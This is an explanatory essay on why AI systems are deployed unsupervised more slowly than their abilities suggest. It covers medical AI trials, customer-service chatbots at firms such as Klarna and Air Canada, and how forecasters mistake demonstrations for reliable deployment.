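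In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes drugs that people are likely to abuse, such as strong painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. The state is therefore also relying on renewals being low-risk, since a doctor has already chosen the drug.

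| Decision | What the software leaves to people | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person have more than mild retinopathy? | Poor photographs (4% of people in the trial) | An unnecessary eye examination |
| Is this chest X-ray normal? | Any X-ray it is unsure about (about 92% in the Danish study) | A radiologist reads it, as before |
| Can this prescription continue? | Excluded drugs and doubtful requests | A doctor decides, as before |

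All three systems answer one narrow question and refer uncertain cases to an existing service that costs little compared with the harm of a serious mistake. They differ in how much they refer, partly because a missed case does more harm in some diseases than in others. If the software misses mild retinopathy, the patient will probably have another test in a year, but a patient whose lung tumour it misses may have no reason to come back.

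Someone also has to pay for mistakes. IDx-DR's maker compensates clinics for harm caused by a wrong result if they followed the device's label, which excludes children and people who already have a diagnosis. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its system. These arrangements are still rare, and so are the devices. Eight years after IDx-DR, much of the new work on autonomous diagnosis is still about the same disease. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of another retinopathy system. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

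### Trials that remove some of the people

Hospitals can also use software to reduce the number of people who check each case. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest with the software's help.

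| | Two radiologists | Software with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | About 109,700 | About 61,200 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The result in the last row, published in January 2026, is the most important because it counts cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that radiologists missed or that grow fast. There were 82 in the software group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers only set out to show that the new method was no worse, and they did so with 44% fewer readings. The software never cleared a mammogram by itself. The saving would also be much harder to repeat in the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

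An older generation of mammography software looked good in trials too. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 US clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms, helped by an extra Medicare payment of $7 per mammogram. In a study of 430,000 mammograms described in Works in Progress, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, radiologists who used such software found about half of the cancers in a set of films, while those who read the films without it found 68%. Many seem to have assumed that a film without a warning was clear. Clinics that adopt MASAI's method will need to check that their radiologists do not make the same assumption.

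Researchers have begun similar trials of language models. In 2025 OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a comparison covering 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the assistant. Patients were about equally likely to recover in both groups, so the benefit to their health is unproven.

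Patients who use language models without a clinician may gain much less. In a trial led by Oxford researchers and published in 2026, 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group that did not use them. Participants often left out important details or did not pick the right answer from the models' suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

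### Are rare cases the main cause?

Some popular explanations account for why radiologists still have jobs, but not for why software is supervised. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the Works in Progress essay objected that the total time included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so a typical radiologist probably spends a larger share on images. Demand has also grown, with cases up 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

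Suppose a group of radiologists works 100 hours, 36 of them on reading. With 25% more patients, the work takes 125 hours. If software then halves the reading time, the total drops to 102.5 hours, still more than before. Hospitals could therefore need more radiologists even if the software read half the scans alone. But this does not explain why a radiologist still has to check the software's reading.

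Payment rules are part of the reason most medical AI still works under supervision. Medicare pays for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and so does Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. A hospital that let software sign its reports would lose that income even if the software handled every rare case correctly.

Liability and approval are harder to separate from reliability. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. The FDA lets makers of assistive tools show only that their products match existing ones, but makers of autonomous tools have to show that the software will refuse unsuitable scans, which requires reliability on rare cases. The FDA also requires a new approval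 when a maker retrains a model, so approved products lag behind the best available ones partly for procedural reasons.

The payment rule and the insurers' exclusions do not apply to supervised tools, so other obstacles presumably limit their use too. A 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey just 19% of respondents who had begun using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. Most of the tools detect a single condition, and about 60% of them are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. A radiologist would need dozens to get through an ordinary day, and each would still miss any condition it had not been trained to find.

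European regulators had already allowed ChestLink to work alone, but it could clear only 8% of the X-rays in the Danish study, which suggests that reliability limits autonomy more than the law does. However, its makers had set it to be extremely cautious. It missed 1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' radiologists missed more than a quarter in their reports. A less cautious setting would have cleared more X-rays and might still have missed fewer abnormal ones than the radiologists did. Part of the delay therefore comes from holding software to a much stricter standard than radiologists meet. Whether that is reasonable depends on how serious the extra misses would be at a less cautious setting.

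## What happened when companies automated customer service?

If the reliability explanation is right, companies should have automated easy customer service conversations early and kept people for the rest. Most did roughly that, and some that tried to go further had to bring people back.

### Klarna

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a chatbot running on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. Its announcement, in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, claimed that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished their chats in under two minutes instead of 11. These were Klarna's own figures, and Fortune (2024) noted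 that the company had recently faced steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock market listing.

A year later Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do". By May 2025 he was saying that the company had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality", according to Fortune (2025).

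Klarna changed much less than the many reports of a retreat from AI implied. It was testing freelance agents who would log in from home. The pilot had two, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg interview. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the freelancers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whose work Klarna outsourced. The plan was therefore to replace one group of people with another, and to promise customers that they could always reach a person.

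The chatbot meanwhile took on more work. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

### Commonwealth Bank and McDonald's

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 it planned to replace with a voice bot that answered incoming calls (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank said the bot had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

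The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and withdrew the 45 cuts, as *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports. The bank apologised and let the affected staff stay or leave with a payment.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week did not justify cutting 45 jobs. If those employees each worked 37.5 hours a week, the calls would have had to average about 50 minutes to fill their time. A bank spokesman described the bot's work as "simple queries", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). At five minutes each, 2,000 such calls are the work of four or five people, or perhaps nine if staff spend half their time between calls. The bank therefore cut too many jobs even if the bot answered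 every call perfectly, unless it expected the bot to take over many more calls later.

In October 2021, McDonald's began testing automated voice ordering with IBM at about 100 drive-throughs. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July. Customers had posted videos of wrong orders on TikTok, but McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. In a memo obtained by Restaurant Business, McDonald's cited "successes to date" and said it planned to choose another voice system by the end of the year. It probably dropped IBM's system because the system made too many mistakes or cost too much. Just over a month after McDonald's announced the end of its test, Taco Bell was expanding its own automated ordering, Fortune (2024) reported.

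Drive-through mistakes cost little, but automation also saves little labour on each order. If a worker paid $15 an hour spends a minute on each order, the machine saves 25 cents. If a wrong order costs $5 to remake, the break-even rule allows the machine at most five more wrong orders per 100 than the worker, even if the software is free.

### Automation that lasted

Salesforce, which sells business software, has kept its customer support job cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had reduced its support workforce by roughly half, according to ITPro's *They’re more productive than ever* (January 2026). LatestLY's *Salesforce Layoffs 2026* (2026) reports a drop from 9,000 to about 5,000, or about 44%.

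Salesforce sells the AI agents that it credits for the cuts, so Benioff was also promoting its products. But the company has since invested in the same approach, agreeing in June 2026 to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly called Intercom, which makes AI agents for customer service (Salesforce, 2026).

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, automated part of its customer service without mass layoffs, so layoff counts would have missed the change. Its chatbot handles about 47% of customer service enquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* (July 2026), and the company retrained many of its staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs.

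### What a resolution rate hides

Companies commonly judge a service chatbot by its *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, and its *resolution rate*, which is meant to be the share in which the chatbot solved the customer's problem. Companies often have to guess at the resolution rate, for example by counting a conversation as resolved if the customer does not write again within a few days. Both rates can therefore count a customer who gave up the same way as a satisfied one.

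Suppose 700 of a chatbot's 1,000 conversations end without a transfer to a human agent. In 560 of them the customer got the right answer, in 100 the customer gave up, and in 40 the customer believed a wrong answer. The containment rate is 70%, but the chatbot solved only 56% of the problems. If the 100 who gave up then phone the company, it gets 100 new calls and may not connect them to the chatbot.

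Klarna's figure for repeat inquiries is a better measure than containment because it counts people who come back, but it still misses those who stop using Klarna.

These rates also count every conversation equally, although some take a human agent far longer than others. In the next example, 800 of 1,000 customers have an easy question, such as when a parcel will arrive, and 200 have a hard problem, such as a disputed charge.

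| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Time a person needs for each | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes on average |
| Total staff time without the chatbot | 40 hours | 60 hours | 100 hours |
| Conversations the chatbot resolves | 720 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 740 (74%) |
| Staff time saved | 36 hours | 6 hours | 42 hours |

The chatbot resolves 74% of the conversations but saves only 42% of the work. For every 100 hours of work before the chatbot, a manager who cut staff by 74% would have enough people for 26 hours but would need 58. The remaining staff would also look slower, because the average conversation they handle now takes 13 minutes instead of six.

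Klarna's figures suggest a similar gap. If 700 agents each work 160 hours a month, 2.3 million conversations is about three minutes of work per conversation, although Klarna said customers used to need 11. Either its agents handled nearly four chats at once or the chatbot's conversations were easier than average. And if "few thousand" outsourced agents means 3,000, the chatbot handled two-thirds of the chats but did only about a fifth of the work. (This comparison is loose, since some of those agents may have answered phones or emails.)

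Wrong answers can turn the saving into a loss. Suppose the chatbot also gives wrong answers to 1% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and hands staff the other questions it does not resolve. Staff cost $25 an hour, a wrong answer to an easy question costs $5 to fix, and a wrong answer to a hard one costs $100 in refunds and lost customers.

| | Chatbot tries every case | Chatbot passes all hard cases to people |
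|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 77% | 73% |
| Labour saved | $1,050 | $900 |
| Cost of wrong answers | $2,040 | $40 |
| Result | $990 loss | $860 gain |

The table leaves out the price of the software and the mistakes people would make. A manager whose bonus depends on containment would choose the version that loses money.

To avoid the loss, the company has to know which cases are hard before the chatbot answers them. Agents' confidence scores were little help in identifying them on τ-bench, but a company can also sort cases by subject and send every disputed charge to a person.

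### One wrong answer at Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the actual rule, that the airline did not accept claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund. Air Canada refused, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

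Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online tribunal for small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and made a misleading statement without taking reasonable care to get it right, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the airline's argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, saying customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

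If Air Canada measured containment, this conversation probably counted as a success, because the chatbot answered and the customer booked. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount was, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the real rule.

A company that saves $5 per conversation would need about 160 conversations to cover the cost of this one mistake. The larger risk is that the chatbot repeats the mistake to everyone who asks. A thousand successful claims like Moffatt's would cost about $650,000.

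The ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out. It also doesn't show how often current chatbots make mistakes, because Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked and Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But companies that use newer models still face the same question of who pays for a wrong answer.

### Forecast and reported job cuts

Surveys found far fewer job cuts than talk of mass layoffs suggested. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025. Of these, 20% said they had cut agents because of AI, and 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customers.

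Gartner (2026) reported in April, apparently from the same survey, that 31% of executives had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs by March 2027. A day later, it reissued the release with a new headline about the 85% who were expanding the responsibilities of their human agents. Gartner sells advice to the executives it surveys, so it benefits both when they fear falling behind on AI and when they fear cutting too many staff.

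Estimates of rehiring measure different things.

| Publisher | Figure | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026 | Forecast that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire by 2027 | Sells advice to service managers |
| Robert Half, 2026 | 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later refilled it | A staffing firm, which earns money when companies hire |
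| Fortune, November 2026 | Nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI are being asked back | A news report |

Gartner's figure comes from its February forecast, Robert Half's from IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, and the last from Hong (2026), in *AI rebounding*. The share of companies that rehire can be much larger than the share of jobs they restore. If ten companies each cut 100 jobs and five of them each refill ten, half the companies have rehired but 95% of the cuts remain. The Robert Half and Fortune figures also cover many kinds of work besides customer service.

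### Why companies brought people back

Reliability is only one of the reasons for rehiring. Among the managers in Robert Half's survey who had rehired, 40% cited knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, 38% cited a greater need for human oversight or quality control than expected, and 35% cited smaller productivity gains than expected. Only the second reason is clearly about reliability. The first may often reflect poor integration, because software cannot follow an unwritten procedure or change a record it cannot access.

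Some customers want a person no matter how good the software is. In a Gartner survey of 5,801 US customers, 54% trusted human agents more than AI for recommendations about products or services, and 32% trusted AI more, according to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*. The question covered only recommendations, and bad experiences with older chatbots may have shaped the answers. Still, Klarna promised a human to anyone who wants one but kept expanding its chatbot, so customer preference explains the promise better than the chatbot's error rate does.

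Broader economic conditions also make these cases harder to interpret. Gartner thinks they influenced most of the recent job cuts. When a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, its later rehiring is weak evidence that the AI failed.

Partial automation therefore spread about when the reliability explanation predicts. Klarna's chatbot took over two-thirds of its chats in a month, and Ingka's now handles nearly half of its enquiries. Executives forecast full replacement too early, partly because they treated the share of conversations a chatbot handled as the share of work it did. In the example with 1,000 customers, a chatbot that resolved every easy question and 10% of the hard ones would leave 54 of the original 100 hours of work. To get below 30 hours, it would have to resolve more than half of the hard cases, including disputes in which a wrong answer costs far more than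 the labour saved.

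## How do forecasters mistake a demonstration for a deployment?

Forecasters have to judge systems that nobody has built yet. They often predict when AI will first do a task, and readers mistake that for the year when companies will rely on AI to do it.

### Questions about what AI can do

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them when various tasks would be "feasible" for AI. A task was feasible if one of the richest laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", so it can count as feasible before any system does it. The survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

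The researchers' combined forecast gave that event a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116. The two events are almost the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. They suggest that some people may have been thinking of adoption when they answered about occupations, despite the instruction. If so, part of the gap is the time researchers expect between ability and use. But small changes in wording also moved the answers a lot. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the first event 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

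The word "availability" can have the same effect as "feasible". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 2018 survey that asked about the availability of level 4 cars by the end of 2019. One forecaster might count a car that a company was testing with nobody at the wheel, while another might count only cars that the public could book, which became possible in October 2020.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asked *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question, which now has the more modest title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, would be settled "by direct demonstration" or by a credible statement from the developers. The system had to "reliably" pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, but the question gave no number for "reliably".

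*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), uses precise thresholds. Panelists estimated when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

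| Question | What has to happen | Required reliability | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks | A laboratory could build it within a year | Better than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, all occupations | The same | Better than human workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A demonstration or a developer's statement | "Reliably" | October 2027, as of October 2025 |
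| Forecasting Research Institute, eight-hour tasks | A test result | 80% | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A product on sale, which most panelists agree is AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

None of these questions is about when anyone will let an AI system work unsupervised. The AGI question comes closest, but a product can be on sale for years before a hospital or bank relies on it.

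Questions with a clear threshold also seem to attract less interest. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had forecast when weakly general AI would arrive. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025) had one forecaster, though it covered only Google models of a particular size.

### Taking the best run as typical

Karpathy once made this mistake. In his interview with Patel, he recalled riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one perfect drive rules out only failure rates above 95%.

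Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way if a forecaster combines the successes of several models. One Forecasting Research Institute survey asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. A reader of the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one of the benchmark's 15 problems, and together had solved three different ones. It was therefore true that AI could solve 20% of the problems, but a programmer using any one of the models would have had a success rate of about 7%.

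### Taking a 50% success rate as competence

Some people treat a time horizon as the length of task that an AI system can be trusted with. In a discussion under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, one commenter wrote that AI systems "completing" month-long software tasks would be a big sign that AGI was plausible within a few years. Another added up the doubling times and reached 2029. The commenters may be right about AGI, but a model with a one-month horizon would fail half of those tasks. METR warned in January 2026 that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. (An eight-hour horizon at 50% may be only minutes at 99%.)

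An 80% threshold reduces this problem but still allows one failure in five. If experts are right that models will reach 80% on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the error rate would still have to halve about 4.3 times to reach 1%. That would take until 2031 if each halving takes four months, or 2034 if each takes a year.

### Counting in percentage points

A forecaster who extends a line of accuracy scores can be wrong in either direction. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* gives overall scores on METR's tasks of 66% for OpenAI's o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR published those models' results eight months apart in 2025. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% after another 22 months. But the error rate fell from 34% to 25%, or by about a quarter. If it kept falling by the same proportion every eight months, a model would still fail about 11% of the tasks after 22 months.

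A sceptic could use the same scores to argue that a year of heavy investment had added less than ten points, even though the 50% horizon roughly tripled between those two models. The commenter doubted that either figure showed how much more useful the models had become.

### Leaving out proof and rollout

GM's plan to launch driverless taxis in 2019 left too little time after the car could drive itself. Cruise first tested with nobody in the car in December 2020, then waited 18 months for permission to charge for rides. Even if it had started those tests in January 2019, the same wait would have taken it past GM's deadline.

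Some forecasts avoid this mistake by defining the event they predict in terms of how AI is used. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will become an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company would have to trust the system before making that choice. But this would be only one company, with more expertise in AI than almost any other, so we could infer little from the date about when a bank or a hospital would deploy such a system.

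### How to turn an error rate into a date

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by starting from the error rate and the threshold:

1. State the task and the highest error rate that would be acceptable for unsupervised use.
2. Measure the current error rate on ordinary cases, counting every run.
3. Work out how many times the error rate has to halve: log₂(current rate ÷ acceptable rate).
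4. Multiply by the *halving time*, the time the error rate takes to fall by half, and use a range for it.
5. Add time for proof and rollout.
6. Check whether a narrower operating domain, or deferral, would make the target easier.

Suppose a system gets 10% of cases wrong and the threshold for deployment is 0.1%. The error rate has to fall a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 halvings. That would take about 27 months if the error rate halves every four months, or about 6.6 years if it halves every year.

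A company cannot easily prove that a system's error rate has just reached 0.1%, so it would do better to wait until the rate halves again, to 0.05%. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would then need about 12,400 checked cases for an 80% chance of showing that the system meets the threshold. The table assumes that the company checks 100 cases a day and takes six months to roll the system out.

| Step | Halving time of four months | Halving time of a year |
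|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 0.1% | 27 months | 80 months |
| One more halving | 4 months | 12 months |
| Checking 12,400 cases | 4 months | 4 months |
| Rollout | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **3.4 years** | **8.5 years** |

Six months would be too short for a taxi fleet and too long for a chatbot like Klarna's.

The last step of the procedure can change the answer more than the choice of halving time. Suppose 60% of the cases are simple, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 40% have an error rate of 22%, for an average of 10%. If mistakes on the simple cases do less harm, so that a 0.5% error rate is acceptable, the system needs only two halvings there, which take eight months to two years. The hard cases need 7.8 halvings, which take 2.6 to 7.8 years. Proof and rollout take additional time for both groups. The forecast should therefore give two dates, because a single date for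 the whole task would be wrong for many of the cases.

A forecast has to start from the error rate on the task itself. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision than for software tasks. In January 2026, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Where does the halving time come from?

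The best evidence for a halving time comes from running the same test on successive versions of a system. On Princeton's 26 airline tasks, the error rate nearly halved in the four months between the releases of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 39.7% to 20.5%. It fell from 41% to 19% between two generations of Google's Gemini Flash released 13 months apart, or about one halving a year. Both halving times in the example therefore have some support, though from the same small benchmark.

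METR's time horizons are another source, but doubling the horizon does not halve the error rate. Ord noted that newer models have improved mainly in *λ*, the scale of the Weibull curve, while its shape *κ* has barely changed. On short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly (*t*/*λ*)^*κ*, so with a *κ* of 0.6, doubling *λ* divides the error rate by only about 1.5, and halving the error rate takes 1.7 doublings of the horizon. The table shows how long it would take to get from 10% errors to 0.1% on tasks of a fixed length.

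| Curve | Doublings of the horizon needed | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 6.7 | 27 months | 47 months |
| Logistic | 7.9 | 31 months | 55 months |
| Weibull, with a *κ* of 0.6 | 11.2 | 45 months | 78 months |

The choice of curve and doubling time changes the date by more than four years. All of these figures also depend on progress near 0.1% being as fast as it was at 20% or 50%, where researchers measured it.

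Karpathy's rule of thumb is that constant effort produces halvings at a constant pace, but Dolgov's is that each halving takes about twice as much work as the one before. By Dolgov's rule, a team whose first halving took four months would need about 33 years for the whole reduction unless it doubled its effort each time. The halving time therefore depends on how fast spending grows, and a forecaster who takes it from years of rapid growth assumes that spending will keep growing as quickly.

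Progress could also speed up if AI systems help improve AI. METR reports that changing a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model, the rate at which horizon growth accelerates, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Are driverless cars a good guide to the rest of AI?

Karpathy expects AI to be deployed slowly in other work where mistakes can do serious harm, as it has been in driving. He told Patel that production software, the code that companies run, resembles driving because one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He thought the possible harm from software was almost unlimited, whereas the harm from a car's mistake has some limit.

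In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that many "speed limits" delay the economic effects of a new capability, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. According to the British magazine Prospect, they expect the transformation to take decades, partly because of safety and edge cases.

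Their best evidence is driverless cars and Epic's first sepsis model. In both cases the product was worse than its demonstration, so the problem was not that people were slow to see the benefits of a finished product.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, agrees that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A more direct objection is that driving is an unusually bad model for office work. A programmer can try a piece of code three times and keep the best attempt, which a car cannot do at a junction, and coding assistants spread before they were reliable.

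The pace of improvement is also different. METR estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper in March 2025, whereas Waymo took about five years to get from Mahan's ride to a public service in Phoenix. Forecasters have already underestimated the speed of adoption by at least one measure, since AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than they predicted, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

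However, a faster-growing horizon doesn't reduce human work at the same rate. METR points out that an AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. If each takes 50% longer, the total time spent helping falls by only a quarter.

Both sides have good evidence because each has chosen the work that suits its argument. The procedure carries over from cars to another job, but with that job's own threshold and starting error rate. Driving is a good guide to work in which mistakes are serious, hard to spot and impossible to undo, such as surgery or moving large sums of money, but a poor guide to drafting, where the writer reads the result anyway. I don't think anyone has measured how much of the economy is in each group, and the disagreement over "decades" depends largely on that share.

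Even as a cautionary example, self-driving cars support "years" better than "decades" for a first service, since the companies that launched one were between 2.5 and 4.5 years late. "Decades" fits the wait for cars that can drive anywhere, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by transformation.

### Dismissing a forecast without a threshold

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by pointing to rare cases without saying how much they matter. The argument that edge cases will delay AI in most fields because they delayed driverless cars works only if most fields need something like a car's reliability. The earlier break-even example put the threshold at 11% for a job in which a mistake costs $50, so the system that errs in 10% of cases is already good enough for that job, unless some of its rare mistakes cost far more. For a job with a threshold of 0.1%, its error rate would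 have to halve 6.6 times. Listing the system's strange failures doesn't show which of the two jobs it can do.

A forecaster who says a system will not be ready for 20 years should also be able to give a current error rate, a target and a halving time that imply that delay. For the system with a 10% error rate and a target of 0.1%, the error rate would have to halve only about once every three years, much slower than any of the rates above.

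### Forecasts of AI progress that were too low

Forecasts about what AI can do have often been too pessimistic, even while forecasts of unsupervised use were too optimistic.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Median expert, late 2025: the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) will be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Median expert, spring 2026: the longest 80% horizon will be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April |
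| Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025), a prediction market: a 30% chance of 16 hours or more at 50% success | METR reported at least 16 hours in May 2026 |
| AI researchers, 2023: 22 years until AI can prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs that software had checked |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because 33% was five problems out of 15, and a model with a true success rate of 12% could occasionally do that well by luck. The third row is also uncertain, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

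Some forecasts of 2025 benchmark results were too low, but those from participants in the AI Futures Project's survey were about right. The participants also expected human-level AI by about 2030, so they were probably more optimistic about AI than most experts.

The mathematics in the last row comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster checked her January predictions in August. She had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year, and decided it had done so "in spirit". Critics told her AI agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write such a paper. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

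She had also given a 20% chance that an AI agent would organise a wedding for 100 guests, including the venue, the caterers and the seating plan. By August, that was still far off, and she blamed the agents' reliability and judgment. There was no documented example of an agent organising even a child's birthday party, which she had thought 80% likely, although agents seemed able to do each part.

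Reliability explains much of the difference between using an AI agent to prove theorems and using one to plan a wedding. Proof-checking software can easily reject a thousand wrong proofs, so the agent needs to succeed only once. But if an agent books a caterer for the wrong date, nobody may notice until the wedding day.
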